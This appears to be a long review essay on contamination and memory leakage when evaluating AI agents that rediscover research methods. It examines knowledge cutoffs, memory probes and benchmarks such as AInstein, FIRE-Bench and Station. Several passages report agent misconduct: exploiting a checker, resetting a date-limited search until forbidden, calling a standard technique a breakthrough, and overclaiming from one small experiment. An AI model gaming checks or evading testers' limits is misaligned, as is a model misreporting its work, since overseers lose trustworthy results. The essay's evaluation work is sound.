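A stated cutoff may apply only to pretraining data. Developers then train the model further, for example on users' preferences between answers, and Paleka and colleagues note that this additional data can leak a small amount of information from after the cutoff.

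Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. They can't confirm that later data leaked into its training, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day. But the case does show that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks the information, since one line in the prompt reversed the denial.

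Researchers sometimes add later text to a model's training themselves. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that proposes research ideas, and tests it on the problems behind 277 machine-learning papers from 2026. The agents could search only literature from before 1 January 2026. But to train one version, the researchers rewarded its model partly for agreement with 14,500 other papers from the same months as the test papers. Although they removed duplicates between the two sets, a training paper could still pursue the same idea as a test paper or build on it. The trained version scored 74.6% overall and the untrained version 73.5%, so any leakage from the training papers can't have added much to the score.

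A product can also change without a new name. According to Paleka and colleagues, most developers don't alter a model's weights after release, so testers who choose a dated version can be fairly confident that its weights haven't changed. The software around the model changes more often. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly included Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A system prompt is unlikely to describe a new algorithm, but coding agents may also load tool instructions and library documentation, which their developers can update at any time.

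For these reasons, the release date of a fixed version is a safer limit than its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues call it a strict upper bound, apart from changes to the system prompt, though they suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough in practice. If we use the release date, four of the five models that Liu and colleagues evaluated could have trained on some of the 2026 papers, because those models came out between March and May of that year. The fifth, GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025, before all of the papers.

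### When the method became public

Researchers usually date a method by the paper that introduced it, and often date the paper by the conference where it appeared. But authors may post a preprint many months earlier, and some conferences make submissions public during review. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, posts its submissions, reviews and decisions on a public website called OpenReview, so a paper for the 2026 conference could be online in autumn 2025.

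The year labels in *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) show how easily these dates get mixed up. The researchers trained models to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper, using ICLR submissions and machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. They labelled each accepted arXiv paper with the year of its conference, and each one they presumed rejected with the year of its upload. An accepted arXiv paper labelled 2026 may therefore have been public in 2025.

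Talks are even harder to date. A speaker may present an idea at a workshop long before writing it up, and slides, a recording or a listener's blog post can then end up in a web crawl. A tester who checks only the paper's publication date will miss these earlier sources.

A model can also know precursor papers published before its cutoff. Suppose an agent's model has a cutoff just before the 2017 paper on CWoLa, and the agent trains a classifier to tell two mixtures apart. The agent could not have recalled that paper, but it could have recalled the equivalent mathematics from older work on noisy labels. A tester needs to date each important part of a method, as well as the paper that put the parts together.

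### Asking a model what it remembers

Testers who can't see the training data can question the model about a paper. Konan and colleagues compared their system with GPT-5.5, which has a stated cutoff of December 2025, and worried that GPT-5.5 might remember the decisions on their test papers. For 200 papers from each of their two collections, they asked GPT-5.5 in five ways whether it remembered the decision or recognised the paper. They put the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a cutoff of January 2025, for 50 papers from each collection. The table shows how often the models claimed to remember.

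| | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2026 | arXiv 2024 | arXiv 2025 | arXiv 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, title only | 30% | 7% | 44% | 17% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5, multiple choice | 33% | 0% | 73% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, first sentence after the abstract | 52% | 25% | 60% | 39% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, highest of the five questions | 4% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Konan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5's recognition follows its cutoff exactly. The ICLR figures fit this well, but the arXiv figures fit less well because the large drop comes between 2024 and 2025, about a year before the stated cutoff. Given only the title, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember a larger share of the 2026 papers than of the 2025 papers, though the 2026 group is small (seven of 30 papers, or 23%). Perhaps a model retains a paper only after a year or so of citations and discussion. If so, the effective cutoff for individual papers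 is earlier than the stated one, as Cheng and colleagues found for Wikipedia in some older models.

The claims of recognition also depend heavily on how the question is asked. For the 2026 arXiv papers, GPT-5.5 claimed recognition in 43% of cases after seeing a sentence from the paper, and in none when the question was multiple choice. Some of the 43% may be genuine recognition, since preprints can be older than the year on their label. But the difference suggests that these probes measure the effect of the question's wording at least as much as the model's memory.

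Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that it remembered at most 4% of the ICLR papers from either year (one of 26). This is consistent with its earlier cutoff, but it doesn't show that the papers were absent from its training data. Submissions for ICLR 2025 were public in autumn 2024, before the cutoff, and most of the questions were about the decision on a paper rather than its content.

The researchers then gave the models each paper's title and asked for the abstract. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which compares two texts by the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score was at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 in every group, and no answer reached 0.5. Even two unrelated English abstracts would normally score well above 0.005, because they share words such as "the" and "of", so the models probably declined to write an abstract in nearly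 every case. GPT-5.5 had claimed to remember up to 73% of the 2024 arXiv papers, and many of these were probably in its training data. Since the test failed to detect even those papers, a low score is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a paper.

Konan and colleagues used a better check, testing whether GPT-5.5 was more accurate on papers it recognised. The model correctly predicted the decision for 58% of the ICLR papers that it claimed to remember in answer to at least one question, and for 65% of the others. For arXiv papers, the figures were 67% and 66%. Chance could easily produce both differences, so memory of the decisions probably doesn't explain much of GPT-5.5's accuracy. Testers could adapt this check to rediscovery by comparing how often an agent finds methods that its model recognises with how often it finds equally difficult methods that its model doesn't.

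### What no recall in ten papers can exclude

Liu and colleagues ran a smaller check on the five models they evaluated. They chose ten of the 2026 papers at random, gave each model only the titles, and asked it to describe the contents. None of the models identified any of the papers as known work.

Ten papers are too few for much reassurance. If a model recognises a fraction $p$ of all the papers, the probability that it recognises none of ten random ones is $(1-p)^{10}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

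$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

So the result is compatible with a model that recognises about a quarter of the papers, roughly 72 of the 277 in the test set. Pooling all 50 answers would lower the upper limit on the recognition rate to about 6%, but this would treat the answers as independent even though they come from five models answering questions about the same ten papers. Lowering the limit for one model to 1% would have required testing it on about 300 papers, with none recognised.

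Even then, the limit would apply only to recognition by title. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect paraphrased memory or memory of a method, and they don't claim to have ruled out contamination. A model may have learned the method from a code repository or another paper's summary that doesn't mention the title. Training on a text can also make a model slightly more likely to produce a useful step, even if the text can't be recovered from the model. This small effect could matter for an agent that tries many ideas and keeps the one that works.

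### Search tools with a date limit

An agent that can search the web isn't limited to what was published before its model's cutoff. Testers often limit the search to pages from before a chosen date, but Paleka and colleagues found these limits highly unreliable. Website owners update pages without changing the publication date, recent comments and sidebars appear next to old articles, and search engines often can't determine when a page first went online. For example, Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize.

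Search rankings can leak later information even when every page is old. A search for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics near the top, although the date became strongly associated with politics only in 2021. Similarly, if a new scientific method makes an obscure older paper famous, a present-day search engine may rank that paper near the top. An agent that is supposed to be working in the past would then find it much more easily than a researcher could have at the time.

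Liu and colleagues gave their agents an offline database of papers instead of the live web. This is safer, but later work still influenced the database. The researchers followed the reference lists of papers from 2026 and added any cited works that were missing. Some older papers are therefore in the database only because a 2026 paper, possibly one of the test papers, cited them. Their presence is probably a weak clue in a collection of 4.7 million papers.

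Citation leakage can be more serious when a language model prepares the agent's reading material. When summarising an old paper, the model may add a later result from its training data and attribute it to that paper. The agent's notes then contain the answer, dated to the old paper.

The problem statements could also leak the method, because Liu and colleagues used a language model to extract each one from the full paper, which includes the solution. They inspected 50 statements by hand and found none that gave away the method. By the calculation used above, up to about 6% of the statements could still do so.

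None of these restrictions changes what is in the model's weights. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) masked half or three-quarters of the words in the abstracts of famous scientific papers and asked agents to fill the gaps using Google searches limited to results up to a set date. One abstract concerned the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans. With the search limited to before 2008, the agent found nothing useful, reasoned that the work was not yet known, and then completed the text from the model's own knowledge.

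GPT-4o, the strongest of the three models, did about equally well with every search date in the paper's tables. With half the words masked, its output's average similarity to the original abstracts stayed between 0.91 and 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Some of that similarity probably comes from inferring masked words from the remaining ones rather than from memory. Agents also tended to reset the search date, so the researchers had to add an instruction forbidding it.

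### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Telling a model to ignore later knowledge is a simple approach, but it only partly worked when Li and colleagues tested it under the name simulated ignorance. They instructed nine models to use only what was known before January 2023, then compared the models' errors on questions with outcomes from before all the training cutoffs and on questions with outcomes from after them. The errors would have been about the same if the instruction had fully worked, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It worked much better for business questions (91%) than for politics (33%), perhaps because the training data repeat the results of elections and wars so often.

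The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. When Li and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, an automated audit found no reference to later events in more than 98% of the texts, but the models still did better on the questions they were supposed to know nothing about. The three models specially trained in reasoning referred to later events slightly less often than the other six, but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 against 0.067).

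In some cases the leak was obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and listed the parliaments that had ratified the decision. Other cases are open to interpretation. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, a Gemini model wrote that past conflicts suggested a probability of around 10–20%, then answered 4%. Li and colleagues interpret such answers as rationalisations of an outcome the model had already learned. A forecaster with no knowledge of 2023 might also have said 4%, so the averages are much better evidence than this example.

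Memory probably leaks more easily into forecasts than into methods, because even a slight lean towards the right answer improves a forecasting score, while a method usually requires several correct steps. But an agent makes many choices in developing a method, and memory can influence each of them. If the testers had told GPT-5 to ignore CWoLa, it might have left the name out of its report and still trained a classifier on the two files. Its reasoning text wouldn't have been enough to tell whether it remembered the technique. Li and colleagues tested only prompts and leave open whether unlearning would do better.

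### Searching the training data

When developers publish a model's training data, testers can search it directly for the method. Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens from several open datasets to find old copies of Wikipedia pages. They used the first 512 words of each page as a query and retrieved the ten documents with the most similar wording. They counted a document as a copy if its edit distance from some version of the page was less than a fifth of its length.

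Newer tools make such searches easier. Infini-gram finds exact strings in very large collections of text, and OLMoTrace uses it to link passages in the output of the open OLMo models to identical passages in their training data.

If these searches find a copy of the preprint in the training data, the model was trained on it, even if it didn't retain it. Finding no copy is much weaker evidence that the model wasn't exposed to the preprint's content, because such searches easily miss reworded text, like the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they depend on dates and probes.

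### A worked timeline

The following timeline is invented, but each event in it is ordinary. It concerns a method that an agent produces in August 2026.

| Date | Event | Could the model have learned from it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Another group publishes a precursor that solves a simpler case | Yes |
| April 2025 | The author presents the method at a workshop, and the organisers post the slides | Yes, if a web crawl collected the slides |
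| June 2025 | Stated knowledge cutoff | |
| September 2025 | The author posts a preprint | Possibly, through post-training |
| December 2025 | The developer finishes post-training | |
| January 2026 | The developer releases the model as a dated version | |
| April 2026 | The author presents the paper at a conference | No |
| August 2026 | Testers run the agent | Only through search tools, which could find everything above |

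A tester who uses the conference date will report that the method appeared ten months after the model's knowledge cutoff. The preprint came out only three months after the cutoff, and the developer was still training the model during those months. The talk took place two months before the cutoff.

Suppose the agent worked offline and the testers estimated a 5% chance that the slides or the preprint had reached the model. If a match is 60 times as likely with exposure as without it, as on the hard task in the earlier example, the match raises that probability to about 76%.

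The testers would have a much stronger case if the author had first presented the method after January 2026, when the model's weights were already fixed. They would then need to find out how much of the method was in the 2024 precursor.

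## Benchmarks that hide the method of a machine-learning paper

Many machine-learning papers with known publication dates appear every year. ICLR alone accepted about 3,700 in 2025. Most abstracts state both a problem and a solution, so a program can separate the two. Several benchmarks give a model only the problem and ask it for a solution. A judge, usually another LLM, then compares the answer with the paper's solution. This is practical to repeat on a thousand papers, but the result depends heavily on how the problem is worded and on what the judge accepts as a match.

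### How AInstein works

*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025. The set includes all 592 papers chosen for a talk or a "spotlight" but only 622 of the 3,111 ordinary accepted papers, so it leans towards work that reviewers liked.

One model, the Generalizer, read each abstract and wrote the research question in two or three sentences, with instructions to keep the constraints and not hint at the solution. A second model, the Solver, received only this question and proposed a method in three to five sentences. It had no search tool and couldn't run code, so the benchmark tests what a model can produce from its weights.

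Each text then went through two nested critique loops. In the inner loop, the model criticised and revised its own draft up to 20 times. In the outer loop, an external model accepted the draft or returned it with comments, again up to 20 times. The median was five or six model calls per problem. The researchers tried the open models GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B in every combination of the two roles.

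An LLM judge scored the proposals from 0 to 5 on two measures. For Success, it read the problem and the proposal and rated how fully the proposal solved the problem. For Rediscovery, it compared the proposal with the original abstract. A 5 meant the proposal directly stated the paper's core idea or main method, and a 4 allowed minor variations. Only a 5 counts as strict rediscovery. The main text counts a 4 or 5 as a success, but the appendix describes the published success rates as using only 5s.

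When GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the problem statements and solved them, the success rate was 74.05% (899 of 1,214 papers) and the strict rediscovery rate was 19.11% (232 papers), the highest of any combination. If every rediscovery was also a success, about a quarter of the successful proposals matched the paper. When Qwen-235B or Mistral-24B wrote the problem statements, GPT-OSS-120B's rediscovery rate fell to 14–17%. As solvers, those two models matched between 4% and 9% of papers.

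Mishra and colleagues repeated the scoring with a second judge, which gave 84.12% for success and 17.88% for rediscovery. The two judges differed by ten points on whether a proposal solved the problem, but were close on how often it matched the original paper. Mishra and colleagues' text and table captions are inconsistent about which model produced which set of scores.

### Success without rediscovery

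The paper concludes that high success with low rediscovery suggests "genuine problem-solving rather than associative recall". But most problems have several published solutions, so a model that doesn't rediscover the hidden paper's method may still be recalling another one. In one of the paper's examples, the task was to make graph neural networks give reliable confidence estimates on small devices. The hidden paper's solution borrowed spiking networks from neuroscience, while GPT-OSS-120B proposed Bayesian message passing and Mistral-24B proposed Dirichlet Prior Networks. The paper describes both proposals as established approaches, so the models could have recalled them even though neither counts as a rediscovery.

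Suppose every problem had four equally good published solutions and a model recalled one of them at random. It would succeed every time and match the hidden paper 25% of the time, without solving anything. About the same share of AInstein's successful proposals matched the hidden paper, so the success and match rates can't distinguish problem-solving from recall of other people's solutions.

The instructions also lowered the rediscovery rate. The Solver had to propose a "non-obvious, innovative solution", and the critics scored novelty. A model that remembered the published method might not have proposed it because it was already known.

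Success is easier to achieve here than it sounds, because nobody implemented the proposals and a description of a few sentences can leave out whatever would have gone wrong. The critique loops also select for text that an LLM approves of. On a separate benchmark of research plans, revision raised scores by 23–26% when the critic was given the grading criteria but only by about 2–4% when it was not, so the loop is evidently good at fitting a plan to a known grader.

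Mishra and colleagues chose models with training cutoffs before the ICLR 2025 submission deadline to rule out recall of the papers themselves. They acknowledge that some papers could have been public before a model's cutoff, such as GPT-OSS-120B's in June 2024. They don't report rediscovery rates by preprint date, which would have shown whether this mattered.

Their study with human experts used problems from ICLR 2026 papers instead, which the model is much less likely to have memorized. Twenty researchers each compared the model's solution with the published one on eight problems, without being told which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's solution in 73.5% of comparisons for solving the problem and in 65.2% for originality. The two were about equal on feasibility. The study gives no rediscovery rate for new papers, the figure that would have helped most here, because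 the experts recorded which solution they preferred and not whether the two matched.

The experts' preferences are also shaky. Agreement among the experts was low (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The authors also judged a separate tournament, again with anonymous pairs, in which the human abstracts won 17 comparisons and lost one. The experts may have liked the proposals because a proposal can promise more than a description of something people have built.

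### How much the problem statement gives away

The paper's main example of a rediscovery is an associative memory, a network that retrieves stored patterns from partial ones. The published method puts such a network in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which branching trees fit with little distortion. GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral-24B both proposed this. Mishra and colleagues call it a non-obvious construction, but in the problem statement the models were asked for an associative memory for hierarchical data, "given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures". The complaint about Euclidean representations is a strong retrieval cue for a model trained on text about embedding trees in hyperbolic space. The LLM critic rated leakage of the solution at about 2 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 10, so this kind of hint probably counts as acceptable.

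The opposite happened with a problem about speeding up AI agents that must wait for each action to finish. The published solution borrowed speculative execution from processor design, where a chip predicts the next step, starts on it early and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and running the agent's policy locally. Their training data almost certainly covered speculative execution, but the problem statement didn't mention it.

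### Deciding whether two methods are the same

Whether two methods match depends on how abstractly the judge describes them. The two hyperbolic proposals used different mathematical models of the space, but the paper still treats them as a clear case of strict rediscovery. That seems right, but a judge who described the idea more abstractly, as "choose a geometry that suits the data", would find many more matches.

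Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, made the level of description explicit. They collected 327 human entries for six machine-learning tasks, such as classifying bird photographs and forecasting the weather. For each task, LLMs broke the human methods into modules and listed the options that people had used for each module, and human experts corrected the result. Every method then becomes a list of choices, one per module. The distance from an agent's method $a$ to the set $H$ of human methods is the number of modules in which it differs from the nearest one:

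$$d(a,H)=\min_{h\in H}\sum_{v}\mathbb{I}\left[x_v(a)\neq x_v(h)\right].$$

Here $x_v$ is the choice at module $v$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two choices differ and 0 otherwise. The measure ignores both settings such as the learning rate and small differences in code.

Nearly half of the agents' methods had a distance of zero, over 70% had a distance of at most one, and 96.8% fell within the human design spaces. The last figure is less informative than it appears, because a new choice counted as inside the space if it fitted an existing module. A method fell outside only if the modules couldn't express it at all.

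Whether these figures are high depends on how often a match would occur by chance. Suppose a task has five modules with four options each, giving 1,024 possible designs, and 81 human methods are scattered among them at random. The 81 is the largest number of references for any of the six tasks, and the rest of the example is invented. A randomly chosen design would match a human one exactly about 8% of the time, and would differ from one in at most one module about 72% of the time. The agents' 70% would then be about what chance would produce, while exact matches for nearly half of their methods would be far above chance.

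The agents in this study had internet access throughout, and in half of the runs they were also given the human papers and code, so the matches aren't evidence of memory. Yang and colleagues compared each method with between 24 and 81 published ones and found far more matches than AInstein, which compared each method with only one. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that many of AInstein's "novel alternatives" would match some other published paper.

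AInstein also needs a baseline for how often its judge awards a 5 by chance, but the paper reports none. A simple way to measure this is to show the judge each proposal next to the abstract of a different paper on a similar problem and count how often it awards a 5. If $c$ is this false-match rate and $r$ the true rate of rediscovery, the observed rate is $m = r + (1-r)c$. With $m$ at 19%, the true rate would be about 15% if $c$ were 5%, and about 5% if $c$ were 15%.

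### Models as judges of what is new

LLM judges tend to see too much overlap, though this depends on how they are asked. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions from papers accepted at COLM, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the tested models were trained, and the search tool excluded them. He asked six models whether anyone had studied each question, first as a researcher would ask and then as a plain yes-or-no judgment.

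OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra classified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Most of the others labeled the question open but described earlier work as having mostly answered it. Across the six models, the answers included 43 claims that a cited paper came close to answering the question, and 34 of these were wrong according to a separate model check. When asked to check the cited papers one at a time, the six models rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

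A benchmark that asks its judge about one pair of texts, as AInstein does, is closer to the situation in which the models did well. A scientist who asks a chatbot whether an agent's idea already exists is in the situation in which they did worse, and may credit the agent with rediscovering a paper that contains only part of the idea. Zyskind also offers a way to calibrate a judge. He took questions that published papers had answered and changed one core part, such as the method or the outcome, then changed two parts, then moved the question to a distant field. A judge of rediscovery should give lower scores at each step.

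An LLM that judges originality may also mark down the most original papers because it saw them in training. In Zyskind's study, six models assessed research ideas from ICLR 2022 and 2023. They classed as already studied 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel, compared with 28% of those rated least novel. They also recognised the most novel ideas far more often, presumably because those papers became better known.

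Agents also make the opposite error about their own work, mistaking standard methods for new ones. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly treated cosine learning-rate schedules as a creative breakthrough. These schedules reduce the size of a model's training updates along a cosine curve and have been standard for years. An agent's description of its own method is therefore not reliable evidence of whether the method is new.

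### Adapting methods and inventing them

If agents mostly recombine published techniques when they are free to do anything, we should expect their solutions to match the literature. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Final Scores*, using seven frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. For each of 36 tasks, the agents had 2–12 hours to improve a working but deliberately poor program, and an automatic checker scored the result. The researchers took the best of three runs for every model and task, which gave 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted these into eight categories, using the code changes and the agent's journal.

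The 111 solutions in the largest category added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions counted as novel. One, from Kimi K2.7 Code, predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the parts of the image were moving and then correcting the errors. Its components were familiar, but using them for this task was new. Another 16 solutions exploited the way the checker worked.

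Three out of 252 may be an undercount. People reviewed every solution that Opus had labelled novel but not the ones it had labelled conventional, so the review could only lower the number. The tasks also rewarded only the score, and combining known techniques is a sensible way to raise it. We would need to know how many human solutions to the same tasks would be judged novel before calling the agents unusually unoriginal. Li and colleagues limit the finding to this kind of optimisation and say it may not extend to more open-ended discovery.

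### Rediscovering a finding by experiment

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to run experiments and reach a paper's finding, rather than only write a proposal. The main set has 30 tasks, each from a paper about the behaviour of LLMs that appeared at a leading conference in 2024 or 2025. An LLM arranged each paper as a tree, from its general question down to individual experiments. The agent receives the question one level above a main experiment, the datasets and the measure of success, but not the experiment's design or result.

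In one task, the agent has to find how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long prompt. The published finding is a U-shaped curve, with the best accuracy when the document is at the start or the end. To score the agent, an LLM splits the agent's conclusion and the published finding into single claims and checks which ones agree. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the published claims that the agent found.

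Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did best with an average of 46.7, followed by Codex with GPT-5 at 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source agent, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. These runs date mainly from August 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. Scores varied widely between runs. On one task Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

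The agents made most of their errors in planning the experiment or drawing the conclusion, and fewer in the code. The clearest case is a study of racial bias in medical predictions. The study removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. The agents inserted labels into notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race, so they had no clean baseline. Two of the four agents scored zero, and none scored above 34.2.

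An agent could also lose points for a valid finding that the original authors had missed. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that plausible alternatives made up only 5–11% of the claims marked wrong. Most of the others contradicted the published result or were unrelated to the question.

They also compared papers from before and after each model's cutoff, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average F1 scores of OpenHands, with the number of tasks in brackets.

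| | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

With the same mix of difficulties in both columns, o4-mini averages about 33 on each side of its cutoff, while GPT-5 averages 41 before and 35 after. GPT-5's difference comes from the medium tasks, where scores vary so much that chance could explain it. Wang and colleagues see no sign of strong contamination but say the data can't rule it out, which is a fair reading. Nine of the papers fall between the two models' cutoffs. A useful check would be whether GPT-5's lead over o4-mini is larger on those nine than on the rest, since this compares the models on identical tasks.

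They also argue that remembering a paper isn't enough, since the agent must still write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This makes recall less useful, but it can still help. The score depends only on the final claims, and an agent that remembers the U-shaped curve knows which experiment to run and which result to trust. The best score on that task was 91.7, one of the highest in the benchmark, but the task is also one of the most straightforward, so either recall or the task's simplicity could explain the score.

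### Questions without a published answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of dates by using two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One asked how the personas that LLMs adopt are structured and whether they can be controlled. The other asked how to detect changes in the data reaching a model for tables. The team behind each paper wrote a research question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and the open web to produce a paper, which that team reviewed.

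Both sets of authors noted that the agent's first hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. The agent couldn't have recalled those approaches from the unpublished papers, so this is better evidence against recall than anything in AInstein. It is still weak evidence of invention, because the authors judged the resemblance informally, knowing that an AI had written the papers, and because anyone familiar with the field is likely to have the same first ideas.

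The agents then did little to test these hypotheses. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend 36–48 hours on three methods, but it tried one, saw some positive results and stopped after five hours. In the other project, the agent dropped each hypothesis after a small failed experiment and wrote a paper claiming that the approach doesn't work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although the literature reviews and the engineering impressed them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex failed in similar ways.

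Two projects are too few for a general estimate, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may favour their own way of answering the question. An agent can also use published methods even when the answer to its question is unpublished. Nguyen found no original positive contribution in the paper on tabular data, and said part of it was "exactly" what an earlier group had done.

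## Station: agents given only a paper's research question

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished research questions gave up their hypotheses after a few hours or one small failed experiment. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, adapted a research environment called Station so that agents would work on a hard question for longer. They gave the agents the research question of a published paper, withheld its results, and counted how many of its findings the agents reached. These agents had to support each finding with experiments, whereas AInstein's models only had to propose a method.

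### How Station works

Station simulates a small research community. Du and Chung introduced it in *The Station* (2025) and used it for problems with a numerical score. In each round of a run, every agent receives a message from the environment and sends one response. Agents can request experiments, publish papers in an internal archive, write to each other and post on a forum. A coding assistant built on GPT-5.5 writes and runs the code for their experiments. Each agent leaves after at most 150 rounds, and a new agent built on the same model replaces it, sometimes with its predecessor's notes.

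Each run lasted 300 rounds and began with six agents: three built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents had no web access.

An open research question has no score to show agents their progress. Du and Chung expected agents to drift towards questions that are easy to study and then justify them as important, so they added two mechanisms. One is the Supervisor, a role that a GPT-5.5 agent takes on after publishing a paper. The other agents must send the Supervisor a research proposal and commit to it for at least 60 rounds. The Supervisor rejects almost all requests to change direction early, but is instructed not to suggest topics. It can't run experiments or publish, so once a GPT-5.5 agent takes the role, the Gemini and Claude agents do most of the research.

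The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, has each agent stop every 50 rounds and review its own work as if it were an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews, whatever model the agent normally runs on. The system picks each prompt at random from a pool that includes prompts for writing a 60-round plan, proposing new ideas, and checking whether the agent has overinterpreted a result or changed direction too soon.

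After the last round, a separate GPT-5.5 agent reads the records and writes a report of about 8,000 words. It can't run new experiments.

### Three papers split into findings

Du and Chung chose three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, one from 2025 and two from 2026.

The planning paper examines whether a network that learned by trial and error to solve a box-pushing puzzle also learned to plan, although nobody built a planning procedure into it. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a concept, such as a future move, from a network's internal activity. They found plans that the network refines step by step, and altering these plans changed its moves.

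The low-rank paper treats an LLM's outputs as a table, with a row for each context and a column for each possible continuation. Low rank means that a few rows are enough to reconstruct the others as weighted sums. The paper found that the table is approximately low rank, and that the same weights work for different continuations. One can therefore estimate a model's outputs in one context from its outputs in others.

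The memory paper is about recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and store what they remember in a fixed-size hidden state. The researchers trained these networks to recall an input after a set delay. They explain how the networks represent time, how they forget, and which inputs they drop when the hidden state is too small.

Before any runs, Du and Chung split these papers into 11, 12 and 10 findings. A grader built on GPT-5.5 read the original paper and the agents' report, then scored each finding 0 or 1. A finding scored 1 only if the report stated the same claim, gave direct evidence for it and did not contradict it elsewhere. Each task had three runs, each run had three reports, and the grader scored each report three times.

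Du and Chung compared Station with OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which a central agent assigns tasks to others, and AI Scientist-v2, which searches a branching tree of experiments. Both had at least as much time for experiments as Station had on average for the same task. The table shows the average share of findings that each system recovered.

| | Planning | Low-rank structure | Memory | Average |
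|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 rounds | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Station, 100 rounds | 72.4% | 70.4% | 40.7% | 61.2% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2, GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2, Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2, GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |

Some of these findings follow closely from the research question. In the low-rank task, the question is whether LLM outputs have low-rank structure that can support prediction or generation, and four of the 12 findings are essentially that this structure exists. The systems other than Station recovered 86–97% of those four. Station recovered about 56% of the remaining eight, while the others recovered 3–7%, so its lead is larger on the findings that are harder to infer from the question.

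The agents did worst on the memory task, where they recovered only 7% of the findings about how nonlinear networks abruptly discard old information. They often tried instead to improve the networks' memory performance, for which they had a clear measure.

A report loses no points for false or trivial claims, which favours a system that tries many things. FIRE-Bench's score penalises such claims. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The matches therefore came from a larger body of work, much of which this author found uninteresting.

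### Which papers the models could have seen

Du and Chung report that the models' knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated cutoff is January 2025 and GPT-5.5's is December 2025, so January 2026 is presumably Claude Opus 4.8's. They date the planning paper to April 2025, but submissions to that year's ICLR were public in autumn 2024. The table uses these earlier dates for submissions. It also includes two papers from June 2026 that Du and Chung compared with results from two other tasks.

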